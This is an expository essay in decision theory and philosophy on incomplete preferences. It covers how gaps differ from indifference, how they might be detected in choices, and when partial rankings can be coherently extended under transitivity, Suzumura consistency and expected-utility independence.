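This is consistent, but it commits us to saying that a career can be good without being better than one that is not good, which Dorr and colleagues regard as obviously false. They also point out that philosophers who describe incomparable options seldom say outright that neither is better. These philosophers tend to write that we "might claim" so, or that there is no precise truth about it, which is how people talk about borderline cases.

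Dorr and colleagues make a strong case about the word "better", but completeness is a condition on preferences. Suppose they are right and one of the graduate's careers is at least as good as the other. She can accept this without judging that law is at least as good as music, and without judging that music is at least as good as law. She still has a gap on the judgement reading of preference.

Their principle of comparability bears more directly on desire, because "wants more" is a comparative. If the graduate wants both careers, the principle implies that she wants one at least as much as the other. Whether this makes her preferences complete depends on whether preferring law means wanting it more or judging it better. Most decision theorists take preference to be a judgement, so the argument leaves most of them free to accept gaps. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl take comparability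 for granted and argue that its controversial consequences are less implausible than they may seem.

### Ignorance

The simplest explanation of the graduate's answers is that she doesn't know enough. She has never worked as a lawyer or lived as a musician. Suppose that, for all she knows, the value of law to her could be anywhere from £20,000 a year below that of music to £20,000 a year above it. Raising the law salary by £1,000 shifts the range to between £19,000 below and £21,000 above, so she still doesn't know which career is better. She would give the same answers even if one career were far better than the other.

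But not knowing which career will turn out better doesn't by itself create a gap in the graduate's preferences over the options as she sees them now. If she thinks every figure in the range equally likely, the expected difference is zero before the raise and £1,000 after it. An expected-utility maximiser who valued every pound equally would therefore be indifferent at first and prefer law after the raise. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how a coin will land can still prefer one bet on it to another.

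Ignorance can produce a gap if a person has no precise probabilities to work with. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, which is a nuisance to carry, though less of one than getting wet. She would be indifferent if the chance of sunshine were exactly one in three, but suppose she can say only that it is between 20% and 50%. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility at 20%, and leaving it at home has the higher at 50%. On a decision rule called maximality, she weakly prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is at least as high at every probability in the range, so she weakly prefers neither. A small improvement to the umbrella would not change this. Her ranking of being dry, wet and encumbered may be complete, in which case the gap comes entirely from her beliefs about the weather.

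More information should close a gap that comes from ignorance, as a better forecast would settle whether to take the umbrella. It may not help the donor if she already knows what literacy and longer life would mean for the people concerned. But if she still can't rank the two, that doesn't prove there is no ranking, because she might lack information that nobody can get.

### Separating a gap from indifference by choices

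So far the evidence has been what people say or judge. An observer who sees only which career the graduate takes learns very little, since she might take law because she prefers it, because she is indifferent or because she has to take something. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed that choices can nevertheless separate indecision from indifference, if we know every option that she would be willing to take from each menu. The graduate's answers would be these:

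| Menu | Options she would be willing to take |
|---|---|
| law, music | both |
| law, law with the raise | law with the raise |
| law with the raise, music | both |
| law, law with the raise, music | law with the raise, music |

Standard choice theory includes the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that if the graduate would take law when music is available, then from any menu with both, she must be willing to take law whenever she is willing to take music. She breaks this rule on the last menu, where she is willing to take music but unwilling to take law without the raise. An agent who maximises a single utility function never breaks it.

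Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker rule. She may turn down an option only if the menu also has another option that she is willing to take, and she never takes the first option from any menu that includes the second. The graduate obeys this rule, because she never takes law without the raise when she could have it with the raise. So does anyone who is willing to take an option whenever she prefers nothing else on the menu to it.

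On this approach, the graduate counts as indifferent between two options if she would take either and both compare in the same way with every other option. She has a gap if she would take either but some third option compares differently with each. She prefers law with the raise to law but not to music, so her choices reveal a gap between law and music. If every other option compared in the same way with both, her choices could not reveal a gap. Her choices also cannot show whether a gap is due to incomparability, parity, vagueness or imprecise beliefs, because each could lead her to choose in the same way.

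There is also the practical difficulty that a person usually takes only one option at a time. We could offer the same menu repeatedly and count an option as acceptable if she sometimes takes it. But the psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people often give different answers when they face the same choice several times, even when their tastes have not changed.

An agent with complete preferences who makes random errors might therefore take law 50% of the time without the raise and 52% with it, which is easy to mistake for a gap. We would need about 5,000 choices with the raise and 5,000 without it for a difference of two percentage points to be twice its standard error.

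### Other signs of a gap

Because of this difficulty, experimenters have looked for behaviour that might reveal a gap more directly. Cailloux and Destercke describe a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) to count two risky options as incomparable when a person will pay a small price to put off choosing between them. An indifferent person has no reason to pay if she expects to learn nothing in the meantime.

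That condition matters because waiting can bring new information. Suppose the graduate is indifferent now but expects to find out next month whether law is worth £10,000 a year more to her than music or £10,000 less, each with probability one half. If she waits, she can take law in the first case and music in the second, which is worth £5,000 a year more on average than choosing now. She would therefore pay to wait even though her preferences are complete. Stating the probabilities of the risky options removes some of this reason to wait, but a person may still hope to learn more about her own tastes, or may dislike choosing.

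A second possible sign of a gap is a willingness to let a coin decide. Suppose the graduate's preferences are complete and satisfy independence. If she prefers one career, she should choose it over a coin toss between the two, so she should accept the toss only when she is exactly indifferent. That can happen at no more than one salary for the law job. If she asks for the coin at £31,000, £32,000 and £33,000, indifference cannot explain all three answers. But a person with complete preferences that violate independence might prefer the toss to either option, and other people may want the coin so that they cannot blame themselves afterwards.

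Mandler's agent keeps what she already has when she cannot rank two options, but this behaviour is weaker evidence of a gap. The economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok have also modelled it. An experimenter could give some people one good and some another, then see whether either group will swap, even for a slightly improved version of the other good. If people in both groups refuse, they behave as the model predicts. But they would also refuse if they disliked losing a thing more than they liked gaining it, and people with that dislike could still have a complete ranking from each starting point.

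Another approach is to let people answer "I can't compare them". Deparis and colleagues studied how people behave when they have this option. The experimenter then doesn't have to guess what a forced choice means, but the answer also appeals to people who have a preference and don't want to make the effort of working it out. It may also attract people who are indifferent, unless the experimenter offers "they are equally good" as a separate answer.

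Preferences that change with the wording of the question may also indicate a gap. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups to choose a programme against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. The figures were the same, but one group read about lives saved and the other about deaths, and their preferences differed predictably. Cailloux and Destercke count this reversal, like the one over the polluted beach, as evidence of incomplete preferences, though here too people might have a settled view and express it badly.

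Showing people both versions and asking about their answers would help to separate these cases. Savage reported that one of his own preferences changed when he reconsidered the problem. Someone who then calls her first answer a mistake probably misapplied a standard she already had, whereas someone who still finds both answers reasonable more likely had a gap in her preferences.

What a researcher can infer from a choice depends on whether the agent's preferences may have gaps. Suppose a person chooses *a* from a menu of *a*, *b* and *c*, and we know she prefers neither *b* nor *c* to *a*. Cailloux and Destercke point out that if she has a complete ranking without ties that we haven't discovered yet, we can conclude that she prefers *a* to both. If her preferences may have gaps, we can conclude only what we already knew.

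## What is coherent extendibility, and when can preferences be extended?

Coherent extendibility allows an agent to have gaps in her preferences as long as she could fill them without breaking the other rules of rationality. When transitivity is the only other rule, mathematicians know the exact condition under which the gaps can be filled, and it is weaker than transitivity.

### What counts as an extension

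Write ≽ for the agent's weak preferences and ≽* for another relation on the same outcome space. Then ≽* is an extension of ≽ if it keeps all her weak preferences and all her strict ones:

If A ≽ B, then A ≽* B.

If A ≻ B, then A ≻* B.

The first line alone would be useless, because we could complete anyone's preferences by declaring all options equally good. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it keeps every weak preference, but it loses every strict one. Indifference doesn't need a separate line, because A ∼ B just means that A is weakly preferred to B and B is weakly preferred to A.

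Preferences are coherently extendible if at least one of their extensions is complete and satisfies the other axioms of rationality. For outcomes without lotteries, the only other axiom is transitivity. (Lotteries bring in independence as well, which calls for different mathematics.)

The graduate hasn't ranked music against either law job. She could complete her preferences in five ways: by placing music above both law jobs, level with the better-paid one, between the two, level with the worse-paid one, or below both. Any one of these rankings is enough to make her preferences extendible, even if she thinks all five are mistaken.

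### Where the idea comes from

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), Jeffrey described people's actual preferences as fragmentary. We rank small groups of things, but never everything together. In his example, an agent has two short rankings of things that might turn out to be true. The first puts A and B level, both above a necessary truth, which would not be news to anyone, and puts the falsehood of A and of B below it. The second puts C above D, both above the same necessary truth, and puts the falsehood of C and of D below it. Because both rankings include the necessary truth, we can infer that she would rather learn that C is true than that A is false, but we can't infer how she compares A with C.

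Jeffrey took his model from logic and probability. By Lindenbaum's lemma, if we label some sentences true and others false, the labels are consistent exactly when we could extend them to every sentence in the language without contradiction. Jeffrey paired this with a result of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If someone assigns probabilities to a few sentences, she could extend the assignment to a probability function on all the sentences exactly when no set of bets at those odds guarantees her a loss.

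For example, if a person gives one sentence a probability of 0.3 and another 0.8, the probability that both are true must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, but she isn't committed to any particular value in that range. If she then discovers that they can't both be true, she has to revise one of her figures. Jeffrey called the full assignments "unattainable completions" of human states of mind, but we still use them to define when a partial state is consistent.

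Completeness is also one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived a person's probabilities and utilities in 1954. The philosopher Patrick Suppes distinguished axioms that express demands of rationality, including completeness, from "structural" axioms, which only help with the proof. James Joyce reclassified completeness as structural in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Bradley (2015), in a draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (published in 2017), agrees with Joyce, because completeness is a claim about how much an agent has judged. He concedes that, unlike a typical structural axiom, it follows from the standard kind of expected-utility representation.

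Bradley thinks the standard theory is right for someone in "opinionated equilibrium", who has reached a judgement on everything relevant to her decision and worked out all the implications. People are rarely in that state. For people who aren't, he proposes a theory of imprecise beliefs and desires based on coherently extendable preferences.

The condition rests on the view that rationality governs only the judgements an agent has. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, accepts a general form of this view, on which the requirements of rationality concern only how an agent's attitudes relate to one another. This doesn't by itself show that every gap is permissible, because the attitudes an agent has can require her to form another. If someone intends to catch a train and knows that she must leave now to catch it, many philosophers would say that she ought to intend to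 leave now. But the graduate's judgements about salaries don't require her to compare law and music, so her gap is harmless.

### Filling the gaps one at a time

In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that any transitive ranking with gaps but no ties has an extension without gaps or ties. The economist Kenneth Arrow later stated a version that allows ties, and Bengt Hansson proved it in 1968. In this version, every transitive weak preference relation has a transitive and complete extension, provided that each option counts as at least as good as itself.

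The proof fills one gap at a time. Suppose ≽ is transitive and has a gap between A and B. We add A ≻ B and, as transitivity then requires, add C ≻ D whenever C ≽ A and B ≽ D. Such an addition could conflict with an earlier judgement only if the agent already held D ≽ C. But then B ≽ D ≽ C ≽ A, so transitivity would already have given B ≽ A, and there would have been no gap between A and B. The new relation therefore extends the old one, and a similar check shows that it is still transitive.

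If the graduate decides that law without the raise is better than music, then law with the raise is also better than music, so one decision closes both gaps. If she decides that music is better than law without the raise, she still has to compare music to law with the raise. With finitely many outcomes, the process must end, because each step closes at least one gap.

With infinitely many outcomes, filling gaps one at a time may never end, and the proof needs Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. Given any series of transitive extensions of ≽ in which each extends the one before, we can pool all their comparisons into a single relation. This relation is also transitive, because any two comparisons in it already occur together somewhere in the series. Zorn's lemma then guarantees that some transitive extension is maximal, meaning that no other transitive extension adds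 to it. A maximal extension can't have a gap, because we could extend it further by filling the gap with the step just described. The lemma doesn't provide a method for finding this extension.

Transitive preferences are therefore always extendible when transitivity is the only axiom besides completeness, however many gaps they have. This holds even for someone who has never compared any two outcomes.

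### Suzumura's theorem

Preferences can also be extendible without being transitive. If someone prefers x to y and y to z and has never compared x with z, she violates the transitivity axiom, but she can repair this by adding x ≻ z. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition, now called Suzumura consistency. A relation has a complete and transitive extension if and only if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one:

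If x₁ ≽ x₂, x₂ ≽ x₃, …, and xₙ₋₁ ≽ xₙ, then not xₙ ≻ x₁.

The condition is necessary because any extension keeps every link of the chain, so by transitivity it has x₁ ≽* xₙ and cannot also have xₙ ≻* x₁. To show that the condition is sufficient, we first add x ≽ y whenever a chain of existing weak preferences leads from x to y. The result is transitive. It also preserves every strict preference x ≻ y, because cancelling one would require a chain from y back to x, which would complete a forbidden cycle. The gap-filling argument then extends this relation to a complete one.

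An agent with x ∼ y, y ∼ z and x ≻ z has only one strict preference, so her strict preferences are trivially transitive. But z ≽ y, y ≽ x and x ≻ z form a cycle with a strict link, so her preferences have no complete and transitive extension. She has already compared all three pairs, so an extension can't add any comparisons, and the ones she has made are not transitive.

Economists call preferences quasi-transitive if their strict part is transitive, and acyclic if strict preferences never form a cycle. The table compares these conditions for some patterns of judgement over three options.

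| Judgements | Acyclic | Quasi-transitive | Suzumura consistent | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, x ≻ z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x ≻ y, y ∼ z, gap between x and z | yes | yes | yes | no |
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, gap between x and z | yes | no | yes | no |
| x ∼ y, y ∼ z, x ≻ z | yes | yes | no | no |
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, x ∼ z | yes | no | no | no |
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x | no | no | no | no |

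Transitivity implies the other three conditions. Suzumura consistency and quasi-transitivity each imply acyclicity, and neither implies the other. If there are no gaps, Suzumura consistency is the same as transitivity.

Three options form three pairs, and each pair allows four possible attitudes, which makes 64 patterns. Of these, 13 are complete and transitive, 29 are transitive, and 50 are extendible. The 50 include all 37 patterns with a gap, because a cycle through three options has to use all three pairs.

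Suzumura (2005), in *Coherent Preferences, Existence of an Ordering Extension, and the Rationalizability of Choice*, objects to transitive indifference because it would require people to discriminate infinitesimal differences. His own condition, Suzumura consistency, avoids this problem only in part. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between tea with 5 grams of sugar and tea with 6, or between 6 and 7, but prefers 5 to 7. If we record her as indifferent within the first two pairs, her preferences cannot be extended to an ordering, and they violate Suzumura consistency as well as transitivity. If we record gaps in those two pairs instead, her preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency. So whether she meets the condition depends on whether being unable to tell two cups apart counts as judging them equally good.

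### Checking a finite list of judgements

We can apply Suzumura's theorem to a list of judgements by drawing a graph with a point for each option and an arrow from A to B whenever A ≽ B. An indifference gives two arrows in opposite directions, and a strict preference gives a single arrow, which we mark. The judgements are extendible exactly when no marked arrow lies on a loop.

Suppose the graduate has made these judgements about five jobs:

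- Law with the raise is better than law without it.
- Law without the raise and the civil service are equally good.
- The civil service is better than teaching.
- Music is better than teaching.

The only loop runs between law without the raise and the civil service, and neither of its arrows is marked. We can therefore build a completion by treating those two jobs as tied and listing all the options so that the remaining arrows point downwards. One such list is music, law with the raise, the tied pair, and teaching.

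Now she adds that teaching is at least as good as law with the raise. That creates a loop through four jobs with two marked arrows, so no completion exists. We would have missed this by checking the jobs three at a time, because any three of the four include a pair she has not compared.

The check takes little computing time. In 1972 the computer scientist Robert Tarjan published a method for sorting the points of a graph into groups within which every point can reach every other. The number of steps is proportional to the number of points plus the number of arrows. A marked arrow lies on a loop exactly when both its ends are in the same group, so one more pass through the arrows completes the check. For 1,000 outcomes with every pair compared, there are at most 999,000 arrows, which an ordinary computer can check in well under a minute.

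CP-nets are much harder to check for consistency only because a few dozen conditional rules can describe billions of outcomes, each of which is a point in the graph.

Once the graduate finds a conflict, she still has to choose which judgement to give up. Withdrawing either her judgement about teaching and law with the raise or her preference for the civil service over teaching would restore extendibility. In a large graph, even finding the smallest number of judgements to withdraw is NP-hard.

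### Must incomplete preferences be transitive?

If someone holds A ≽ B and B ≽ C but has no view on how A compares with C, transitivity requires her to form one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rationality does not oblige us to form new judgements. Bradley (2015) concludes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that transitivity is too strong once we give up completeness, and that Suzumura consistency should replace it. His example is a teacher who knows her students' abilities only as ranges of scores.

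| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another at a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is definitely better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because Carol is definitely better at maths and Bob at English. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. By transitivity, her first two rankings imply that Ann ranks above Carol. Bradley thinks she may draw that conclusion but is not irrational if she doesn't.

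The example depends on a questionable tie between Bob and Carol. Each is better at a different subject, and we would normally suspect a gap between options with different strengths, as with law and music. If Carol's maths range went up by a point, she would be a slightly better student, but the teacher's rule would still make her equal to Bob. If the teacher recorded a gap between Bob and Carol instead of a tie, the only judgement left would be that Ann is better than Bob, which satisfies transitivity. The teacher has a separate reason to rank Ann above Carol, since Ann's ranges are five points higher in both subjects.

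Bradley's general argument doesn't need the example, however. The usual reply to it is that an agent should accept what her own judgements imply. For any extendible set of judgements, all the completions rank A at least as high as B if and only if a chain of weak preferences leads from A to B. So transitivity requires an agent to accept every ranking that all completions of her preferences share, whereas extendibility requires only that a completion exist. The teacher's judgements have just one completion, with Ann first and the other two tied for second.

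Whether the teacher must rank Ann above Carol seems to depend on what she has considered. Nobody believes every consequence of her beliefs, and a teacher who has never thought about Ann and Carol together has done nothing wrong. But if she has noticed the chain through Bob, and really thinks Bob exactly as good as Carol, she is like someone who believes that it is raining and that rain will stop the match, yet professes no opinion about whether the match will go ahead. Both are declining to draw a conclusion they can see. If the teacher is reluctant to put Ann above Carol, she should probably reconsider the tie between Bob and Carol. Bradley's argument therefore succeeds for judgements an agent has not got round to making, but it is much less convincing for those she withholds after seeing the implication.

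### Infinitely many generations

The use of Zorn's lemma has a striking consequence in welfare economics. Suppose a planner compares possible futures, each of which is an infinite list of welfare levels, one for every generation. Two principles look hard to reject:

- If some generation is better off in one future than in another and none is worse off, the first future is better. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
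- If two futures differ only because finitely many generations have exchanged places, they are equally good. Economists call this finite anonymity, and it expresses equal concern for people whenever they live.

Together these principles leave many gaps. Let 1 stand for a good life and 0 for a poor one, and compare the future 1, 0, 1, 0, … with the future 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Rearranging a finite number of generations never makes either future at least as good as the other for every generation, so the principles don't rank them.

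In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete and transitive ranking can respect both principles. He began with the comparisons the principles determine, which form a transitive relation, and used an extension theorem of Szpilrajn's type to fill in the rest. The planner's preferences are therefore coherently extendible.

But William Zame showed in 2007 that such a ranking has no explicit description, and that one cannot prove it exists without some form of the axiom of choice. This is because, if we pick a future by tossing a fair coin for each generation, any such ranking divides the possible futures into sets too irregular to have a probability.

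Suppose a fair coin is flipped for each of infinitely many generations, and a generation gets 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The mirror image of the resulting future swaps the 1s and 0s. If there is a definite probability that the future is better than its mirror image, the Hewitt–Savage law implies that this probability is 0 or 1, because rearranging finitely many generations doesn't change which of the two is better. The future and its mirror image are equally likely to come up, so "better" and "worse" have the same probability. Both can't be 1, so both are 0, and the two futures are equally good with probability 1.

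The first toss is tails with probability one half. Changing it to heads in those cases improves the future and worsens its mirror image, so a tie becomes a strict preference. The cases with heads first are just as likely, so the future is better than its mirror image with probability at least one half. This contradicts the conclusion that the probability is 0, so the event cannot be assigned a probability. Mathematicians know that they cannot obtain such a set without some use of the axiom of choice.

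Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with a different proof. He showed that any such ranking would yield a "non-Ramsey set", another object that mathematicians can't construct explicitly. So any ranking that respects both principles either has gaps or has no explicit description.

No explicit rule, however long, can give the planner complete preferences that satisfy both principles, so these results defeat the reply that a short rule can give an agent complete preferences over a vast outcome space. The planner can still have complete preferences if she gives up one of the principles. For instance, she could count each generation's welfare for slightly less than that of the generation before and add up the total, but she would then favour people for living earlier. If she finds both principles compelling, her preferences can still be coherently extendible, but complete preferences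 would be ones that nobody could state.

### Why a completion matters if the gap is permanent

When a gap comes from ignorance, a completion matters because the agent may one day arrive at it. If her judgements had no completion, she would have to retract some of them before she could settle every question. The donor's gap between literacy and longer life may be permanent, though, and she may believe that the two are incomparable. She would then think that every completion contains a falsehood. Jeffrey's analogy with logic is weak here. Each sentence in a classical language is true or false, so one way of labelling them all is correct, but no complete ranking is correct if some options are incomparable.

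By Suzumura's theorem, the planner's preferences can be extended to a complete ordering unless they contain a cycle with at least one strict preference. Every link in such a cycle is a judgement she already holds, so whether her preferences can be extended does not depend on her ever completing them. A completion would only prove that there is no such cycle. Even with infinitely many outcomes, each cycle has finitely many links, so any failure is a conflict among finitely many of her judgements. Her preferences can therefore be consistent even if nobody could describe a completion of them.

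The donor might still say that she should be answerable only to a ranking that she could believe, which would have gaps. That turns out to be the same test. Any relation that has a transitive extension with gaps also has one without, because we can fill the gaps by Szpilrajn's method. When transitivity is the only other axiom, the word "complete" in the definition of coherent extendibility adds nothing for her to object to. (Once independence joins transitivity, this needs a separate argument.)

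Fullhart and Martinez (2023) apply a similar idea to rationality in general. In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, they explain that a set of attitudes is coherent if they can all be satisfied together. The donor's preferences pass a test of this sort if all her comparisons could be correct at once, and a ranking with gaps can show this as well as a complete one can.

Her comparisons can conflict in this way only if "at least as good as" is transitive, which some philosophers deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Larry Temkin, among others, and illustrates it with three cars. A buyer might think that speed matters most between the first car and the second, which is at least as fast; safety between the second and the third, which is at least as safe; and beauty between the third and the first, which is more beautiful. She could end up with a cycle and see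 nothing wrong with it. Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which car we compare it with. A buyer who rejects this reply has no reason to care whether her preferences have a completion, and her objection to transitivity would be the same if she had no gaps at all.

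## What does extendibility require when options are uncertain?

When the options include lotteries, an agent's judgements can conflict even if they contain no cycle, because a completion must satisfy independence as well as transitivity. Independence connects judgements that are unrelated in the graph test.

### A conflict without a cycle

Suppose a second graduate thinks of music as a gamble. If it goes well, she will win a permanent place in an orchestra (A), and if not, she will give private lessons (C). The safe alternative is law (B). She makes three judgements:

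- The orchestra is better than private lessons.
- Law is better than a 50% chance of the orchestra, with private lessons otherwise.
- A 40% chance of the orchestra, with private lessons otherwise, is better than law.

The arrows for these judgements form no loop, so her preferences are Suzumura consistent. One transitive completion ranks the options from best to worst as follows: the orchestra, the 40% chance, law, the 50% chance, private lessons. But this ranking puts a 40% chance of the orchestra above a 50% chance of it, which violates independence for anyone who prefers the orchestra to private lessons.

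No other completion satisfies all three judgements either. Any utility function that ranks the orchestra above private lessons can be rescaled so that u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The second judgement then requires law's utility to be above 0.5, and the third requires it to be below 0.4.

### The test for a finite list of judgements

Let p and q be lotteries over the outcomes o₁, …, oₙ. The difference between their expected utilities is

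EU(p) − EU(q) = (p₁ − q₁)u(o₁) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)u(oₙ).

A utility function u agrees with the strict judgement p ≻ q exactly when the sum Σₓ (p(x) − q(x))u(x) is positive. So a finite list of strict judgements has an expected-utility extension if and only if a single u makes this sum positive for every judgement in the list.

We can look for such a function with a linear programme, which maximises one linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the utilities of the outcomes, each between 0 and 1, and a margin t. The programme maximises t subject to EU(p) − EU(q) ≥ t for every judgement on the list. Giving all outcomes the same utility always achieves t = 0. If the maximum is above 0, the judgements are extendible and the utilities in the solution define a completion. We can also include weak judgements and indifferences, using the constraints EU(p) − EU(q) ≥ 0 and EU(p) −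 EU(q) = 0. Computers solve linear programmes in polynomial time, so the test is practical for thousands of outcomes and judgements.

In 1873 the mathematician Paul Gordan showed that if no u gives every difference a positive value, then we can attach weights to the differences, none negative and not all zero, so that the weighted differences sum to zero. Finding such weights proves that no such u exists. For the second graduate, the weights are 0.1, 1 and 1.

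| Judgement | Weight | Orchestra | Law | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra over lessons | 0.1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Law over the 50% chance | 1 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| The 40% chance over law | 1 | +0.4 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Weighted sum | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A raffle with 21 tickets, divided according to the weights, shows why this is a contradiction. One ticket is assigned to the first comparison, ten to the second and ten to the third. In one version, every ticket gives her the option she prefers in its comparison, and in the other, every ticket gives her the option she rejects. Independence and transitivity require her to strictly prefer the first version. But both versions give her the orchestra with probability 5/21, law with probability 10/21 and private lessons with probability 6/21, so she would be strictly preferring a lottery to itself.

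This argument doesn't use continuity, so dropping that axiom would not help her. It also never needs many judgements at once, because if a list fails, some part of it with at most as many judgements as there are outcomes fails on its own.

If her third judgement had been about a 60% chance of the orchestra, the list would have passed, with the utility of law anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6. Every utility function that fits her judgements would then rank law above a 45% chance of the orchestra, so she would be committed to that ranking. She could still leave law and a 55% chance of the orchestra unranked.

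### Sets of utility functions

The linear programme deals with a finite list. For preferences over all lotteries, the main result is the multi-utility theorem of Dubra and colleagues, published in 2004. It assumes that the outcomes form a compact metric space. Any finite set of outcomes qualifies, and so do all sums of money between nothing and a million pounds. It places three conditions on weak preference:

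- It is transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- It satisfies independence.
- It survives limits. If p₁, p₂, … approach p, and q₁, q₂, … approach q, and each pₙ is at least as good as the matching qₙ, then p is at least as good as q.

Preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a set of continuous utility functions such that p ≽ q if and only if every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. The set is unique except for changes that cannot affect any comparison, such as rescaling a function or adding the average of two functions already in it.

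The utility functions can belong to different agents. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, a 2022 paper on lotteries with finitely many possible results, mentions economic cases in which the decision maker is a group of agents, each with a utility function. The group's preferences are those that all its members share.

A function from the set is not always an extension in the strict sense, because it may turn a strict preference into a tie. If one of the first graduate's functions counts only the work itself, it gives law the same value with and without the raise. Evren (2012) points out that the sets in the theorem typically include functions like this. Averaging the functions solves the problem. The graduate's other function gives law a higher value with the raise, so the average of the two does too. The same method works for infinite sets if we average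 a suitable sequence of functions. Preferences that meet the three conditions are therefore always coherently extendible.

Aumann's 1962 result was closer to extendibility than to representation. Bossert and Suzumura (2014), in *Expected Utility without Full Transitivity*, describe it as providing a single function that gives indifferent lotteries the same expected utility and a preferred lottery a higher one. Such a function is an expected-utility extension. Because it leaves no gaps, Dubra and colleagues objected that the result was not a representation theorem. Fishburn (1975), in *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, required only that the function respect strict preferences. Someone whose indifferences are not transitive, like the tea drinker who can't taste one gram of sugar, can meet this weaker requirement.

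Bossert and Suzumura replace transitivity with Suzumura consistency. They assume that the agent can match every lottery with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, but they let her leave two lotteries unranked even when she ranks the matching gambles. Someone attracted to both of the usual choices in Allais's problem could then avoid the conflict by leaving one pair of lotteries unranked. I find this less persuasive as an account of real gaps, because an agent who has matched both lotteries to gambles on the same scale already has what she needs to compare them.

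The size of the outcome space also matters here. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) examines a weaker continuity condition, mixture continuity, which concerns limits along a line between two lotteries. This condition guarantees a set of utility functions when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many, so a theorem that holds for a short list of careers can fail for a continuum of them.

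### Rankings of events that fit no probability

So far the lotteries have had stated probabilities. In most real decisions the agent has to judge for herself how likely things are, and she may be able to say only that one event is more likely than another. De Finetti proposed axioms for such comparisons:

- The ranking of events is complete and transitive.
- Any possible event is more likely than an impossible one.
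- Adding the same event to two others, when it cannot occur together with either, does not change their ranking.

In 1949 he conjectured that, with finitely many possibilities, every ranking that satisfies these axioms fits some probability. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this ten years later with a counterexample that uses five possibilities. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) lists the four comparisons that prevent any probability from fitting their ranking. We can read them as judgements about a race between five runners.

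| More likely to include the winner | Less likely to include the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 |

Each column contains runners 1 and 3 once and runners 2, 4 and 5 twice, so any assignment of probabilities to the runners gives both columns the same total. But the left side should be more probable in every row, so its total should be higher.

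The full ranking covers all 32 events. Someone who had made only these four comparisons could therefore complete them without violating de Finetti's axioms, even though no probability fits them. Her judgements are extendible relative to his axioms but not relative to the axioms of expected utility.

De Finetti's third axiom does not detect the conflict because it compares single events, which, unlike sets of bets, cannot contain runner 2 twice. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, imagines being paid $1 for each chosen event that occurs. The four bets on the left pay $1 in total if runner 1 or 3 wins and $2 if anyone else does, and so do the four on the right, yet she thinks the left-hand bets have better prospects. If she paid a penny for each of her choices, she would end up four cents worse off whoever won. Buehler (1976), in *Coherent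 Preferences*, calls preferences incoherent when reversing some of them would bring a gain in every case, as it would here.

Snow thinks such a person has done badly at a particular task, choosing the set of bets with the best prospects, but hasn't violated a rule of rational belief. Kraft and his colleagues showed that comparisons with extra events, such as coin tosses, can exclude rankings like hers. De Finetti could have used such events, but he distrusted objective probabilities and wanted an account based on the person's own comparisons. For preferences over uncertain options, though, the task Snow describes is hard to avoid, because an agent who acts on her ranking is choosing among bets.

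The conflict can also be hard to spot. It never arises with fewer than five possibilities, and with five, any conflict can be found in a set of four comparisons. But Conder and Slinko found rankings on seven possibilities in which no set of six comparisons cancels out, while a set of seven does. Checking small groups of judgements can therefore miss the conflict, whereas the linear programme checks the whole list at once.

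### Imprecise beliefs and imprecise values

If judgements of likelihood fit one probability function, they usually fit many, as they did for the person wondering about her umbrella. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory for agents like her, who have one utility function and a set of probability functions. Such an agent prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. This resembles the multi-utility theorem, which instead uses fixed probabilities and a set of utility functions.

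When probabilities and utilities are both imprecise, we might combine every probability function in one set with every utility function in another. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, notes that this arises naturally when people assess the two separately, but lacks a compelling axiomatic basis. The more general approach uses a set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function. The pairs are like a panel of advisers, each with her own probabilities and utilities, and the agent prefers an act when all of them do. The adviser who expects rain may also be the one who minds getting wet, and no adviser has to combine her beliefs with another's tastes.

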